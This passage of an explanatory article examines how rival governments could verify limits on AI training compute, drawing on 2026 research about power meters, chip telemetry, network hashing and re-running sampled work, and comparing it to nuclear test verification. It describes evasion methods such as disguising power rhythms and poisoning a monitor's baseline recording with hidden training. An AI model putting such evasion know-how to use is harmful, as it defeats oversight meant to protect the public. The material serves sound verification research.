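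All this applies only to sites the visitors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that, as violations require less computing, hidden sites will be the first thing to defeat an agreement. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined government would find more, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

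### Tests and prototypes in 2026

About once a second during a large training run, the chips finish a burst of heavy computation and exchange results, which takes less power, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply to detect this pattern. With at least two readings a second, the simulated meter detected 96 percent or more of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

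An operator could hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most effective disguise still escaped detection in up to 13 percent of day-long runs, but small-scale training with it took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. The power readings all came from a model of a data centre, so the detection method still needs a trial at a real one.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a related method on an Nvidia H200 chip. A probe on the power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software that had learned only what permitted work looked like flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught, typically within three seconds, all 188 episodes in which short bursts of training alternated with permitted work.

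The monitoring software was vulnerable because it learned from a recording of permitted work. A host that secretly trained a model during the recording could teach the monitor to ignore training. In one case, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss another training run completely, while raising no alarms on permitted work. The visitors therefore need to supervise the recording on the host's own chips and understand those chips well enough to notice a trick. This is the best technical reason for the two sides' specialists to work together in person. American seismologists similarly needed an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site.

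*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips to detect training. Kimpson reports that this method identified training with 98 percent accuracy across nine types of chip, but that detection fell to 43 percent when the training was disguised in one particular way. The visitors would also have to trust readings from hardware that the host controls.

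Detecting training does not tell the visitors how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an Nvidia A100 uses per operation varies about 25-fold, mainly with the precision of the numbers it processes. Even if the visitors knew the declared precision, they could not use a power meter to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. That is a theoretical worst case, but an actual attempt hid 0.41 times the capacity. The bound fell to 0.059 when the visitors could also re-run the declared work and several other conditions held, including a trustworthy way to observe the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet deploy.

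Network monitoring is at the design stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would calculate hashes of everything that entered or left a data centre. An optical splitter would let the host see exactly what the visitors received, so the two sides would not have to trust the same processor. The visitors could later ask for the data behind randomly chosen hashes to be sent to a secure facility for checking. If the host had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one. A demonstration device might cost about as much as a few engineers for a few months. Monitoring of this kind would make it hard to send the results of secret training out over the network, but would not stop the training.

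Re-running part of a job gives more direct evidence that the declared work took place. *OVIG* (2026) explains that results are difficult to reproduce digit for digit in training systems optimized for speed. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore recomputes selected blocks inside secure hardware and accepts small numerical differences. Rival governments would have to agree on how large a difference to accept, since a generous tolerance could allow cheating.

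### An invented joint experiment

The following experiment is invented, to show what measurement errors would mean in practice. The United States and China each host one training run and let the other side measure it. Each host declares that 10,000 chips will work for 30 days at 40 percent of their maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is:

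10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The limit in this example is 10^25, the figure at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The declared run exceeds it by about 4 percent. A real agreement would forbid such a run, but a total this close to the limit helps show how well the instruments can distinguish compliance from violation.

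The table uses the two error margins from the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests. "Almost always" means 97.5 percent of the time.

| | Uncertainty factor of 2 | Error of 30 percent (factor of 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Range for 95 percent of readings of the declared run | 0.52–2.07 × 10^25 | 0.80–1.35 × 10^25 |
| Largest run that would almost always read below the limit | 0.50 × 10^25 (about 14 days) | 0.77 × 10^25 (about 22 days) |
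| Reading that a run exactly at the limit would almost always stay below | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Smallest run that would almost always exceed that reading | 4.0 × 10^25 (about 116 days) | 1.7 × 10^25 (about 49 days) |

Neither method could show that the declared run had broken the limit. If the visitors complained about every reading above 10^25, a careful host using the less accurate method would have to stop its run after about two weeks to avoid a false accusation. If they complained only about readings above 2 × 10^25, they could not be confident of catching a run smaller than four times the limit. But a host could not rely on this leniency, because a run of twice the limit would have an even chance of drawing a complaint.

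Visitors to a data centre have one advantage over seismologists, because they can count the chips and time the run. In 30 days, 10,000 chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A site with fewer than about 3,860 such chips could not reach the limit in that time, so inspectors could clear it by counting its chips, as long as it was not working with other sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. They suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that answers to users can get out but the much larger flow of training data cannot.

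A power meter would add little to the count. If the results for a single A100 applied to the whole site, the meter could not rule out that the host had used the other 60 percent of its capacity for hidden work of the same precision, which would be another 1.6 × 10^25 operations. In most training runs, chips lose much of this capacity while they wait for data, but a host could run the declared job more efficiently than it admitted and use the saved time for hidden work. Under the best conditions that Kimpson and colleagues consider, the hidden work would be at most about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 15 percent of the declared run.

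To let the visitors check the declared job itself, the host could save the model's state every hour and give them a hash of it each time. The visitors would then re-run a random sample of the 720 hours in the neutral data centre. If the host had falsified 72 hours, re-running 29 would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Those 29 hours would take 12 days to re-run on 1,000 chips. If the host had falsified only seven hours, the visitors would have to re-run about 250 for the same chance, which is more than a third of the job. Sampling also cannot reveal work that ran alongside the declared job, so the visitors would still need the power and network measurements.

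### Host, visitors and governments

In this experiment, the host would prepare the site, run the job and keep the original data. The visitors would bring their own meters, supervise the recording of permitted work and, after receiving the hashes, choose which hours to re-run. The governments would agree beforehand on who could enter, what the visitors could take home and what would happen if the measurements differed. They would also have to remove the legal barriers to the visit, and should decide in advance whether to publish the results, since the US government kept the Soviet yields secret in 1988.

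The easiest way to protect the host's training methods would be to train a published model design on public data. Leading developers passed 10^25 operations several years ago, so neither side would need its latest methods. The laboratories could also rehearse with 100 chips for a day, which would test most of the instruments and procedures but would not reproduce the electrical noise of a large site.

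Monitoring would still reveal something about the site. In *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, Mark Daley of Western University in Canada warns that it could show how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Even summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Daley wants the host to be able to check what the instruments collected, kept and disclosed, rather than trust the inspectors' promises. The optical splitter in the network design would allow the host to do this for one kind of data. Harack and colleagues also advise hosts to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware.

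### Where the comparison with a nuclear test fails

Seismic stations in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run lasts for weeks, can stop and start, and may take place at several sites. The hypothetical run, with 10,000 chips, would be at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The 1988 measurements at Semipalatinsk also helped Americans estimate the yield of other Soviet tests remotely, whereas calibrating a power meter helps only where the host lets visitors install one.

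Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, raise a further objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check independently. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. AI has no comparable instrument for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. The objection does not rule out measuring computation, since a power meter is also a physical instrument, but a count of operations does not show whether a model is dangerous.

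The connection between training computation and danger also changes. If developers learned to train an equally capable model with half the operations, a run of 0.5 × 10^25 operations would achieve what previously took 10^25. Even with perfect instruments, the agreement would lose as much protection as it would from a factor-of-two measurement error. Daley adds that a model can gain new abilities without further training by computing for longer when it answers a question. He therefore treats training computation as a useful warning sign for the near term, not as a permanent measure of capability.

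A developer can also copy a trained model before the visitors finish their analysis. The 12 days of re-running in the invented experiment would not matter after a nuclear test, because the explosion would be over, but a model from a forbidden training run might be on computers in several places by then. Daley says that discovering a violation this late provides "information, not a warning", and wants monitoring to continue throughout the run.

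Even with better instruments, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted a right to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate and how much spying it feared. As Daley points out, neither came from a technical calculation. The talks on a complete ban failed, partly over other issues, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

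The same argument could arise over the invented experiment's table. A politician opposed to an agreement could point to the run of almost four times the limit that might go unnoticed, while a supporter could use the same measurements to reply that no sensible government would gamble on such a favourable error. Opponents could then demand more access to reduce the doubt, which would give the other side more reason to fear spying.

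Joint tests can limit how far either side exaggerates in this argument, but they cannot end it. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades testing methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI laboratories would need to test methods much faster, because a method for today's chips might be out of date long before two decades had passed.

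### Which steps need a state?

Much of the 2026 research came from people outside government. Kimpson works at the University of Melbourne and in a private research program, and the company Amodo Design hosted the H200 chip. An AI company could run similar tests with a foreign rival if its government allowed the contact.

| Step | Could a company host it? |
|---|---|
| Test power and current meters on its own chips | Yes |
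| Let foreign specialists supervise the recordings | Yes, with visas and any necessary licences |
| Run the 30-day experiment with a published model | Yes, if both governments allow it |
| Build a network monitor with a rival's engineers | Yes, with export approval |
| Operate the neutral data centre | Only as a contractor, because both governments would have to inspect and protect it |
| Declare every large data centre in the country | No |
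| Set the limit and decide how to respond to a violation | No |

Even the last two steps would not require state ownership. Under Daley's scheme, national law would require private laboratories, cloud companies and data centre operators to keep the necessary records. The two governments would still have to trust the instruments, and neither would be likely to rely on a meter that only a company's employees had tested. A company could find faults in the equipment and show that a visit was practical, as the private seismic stations did in 1986, but government specialists would probably want to repeat the measurements themselves.
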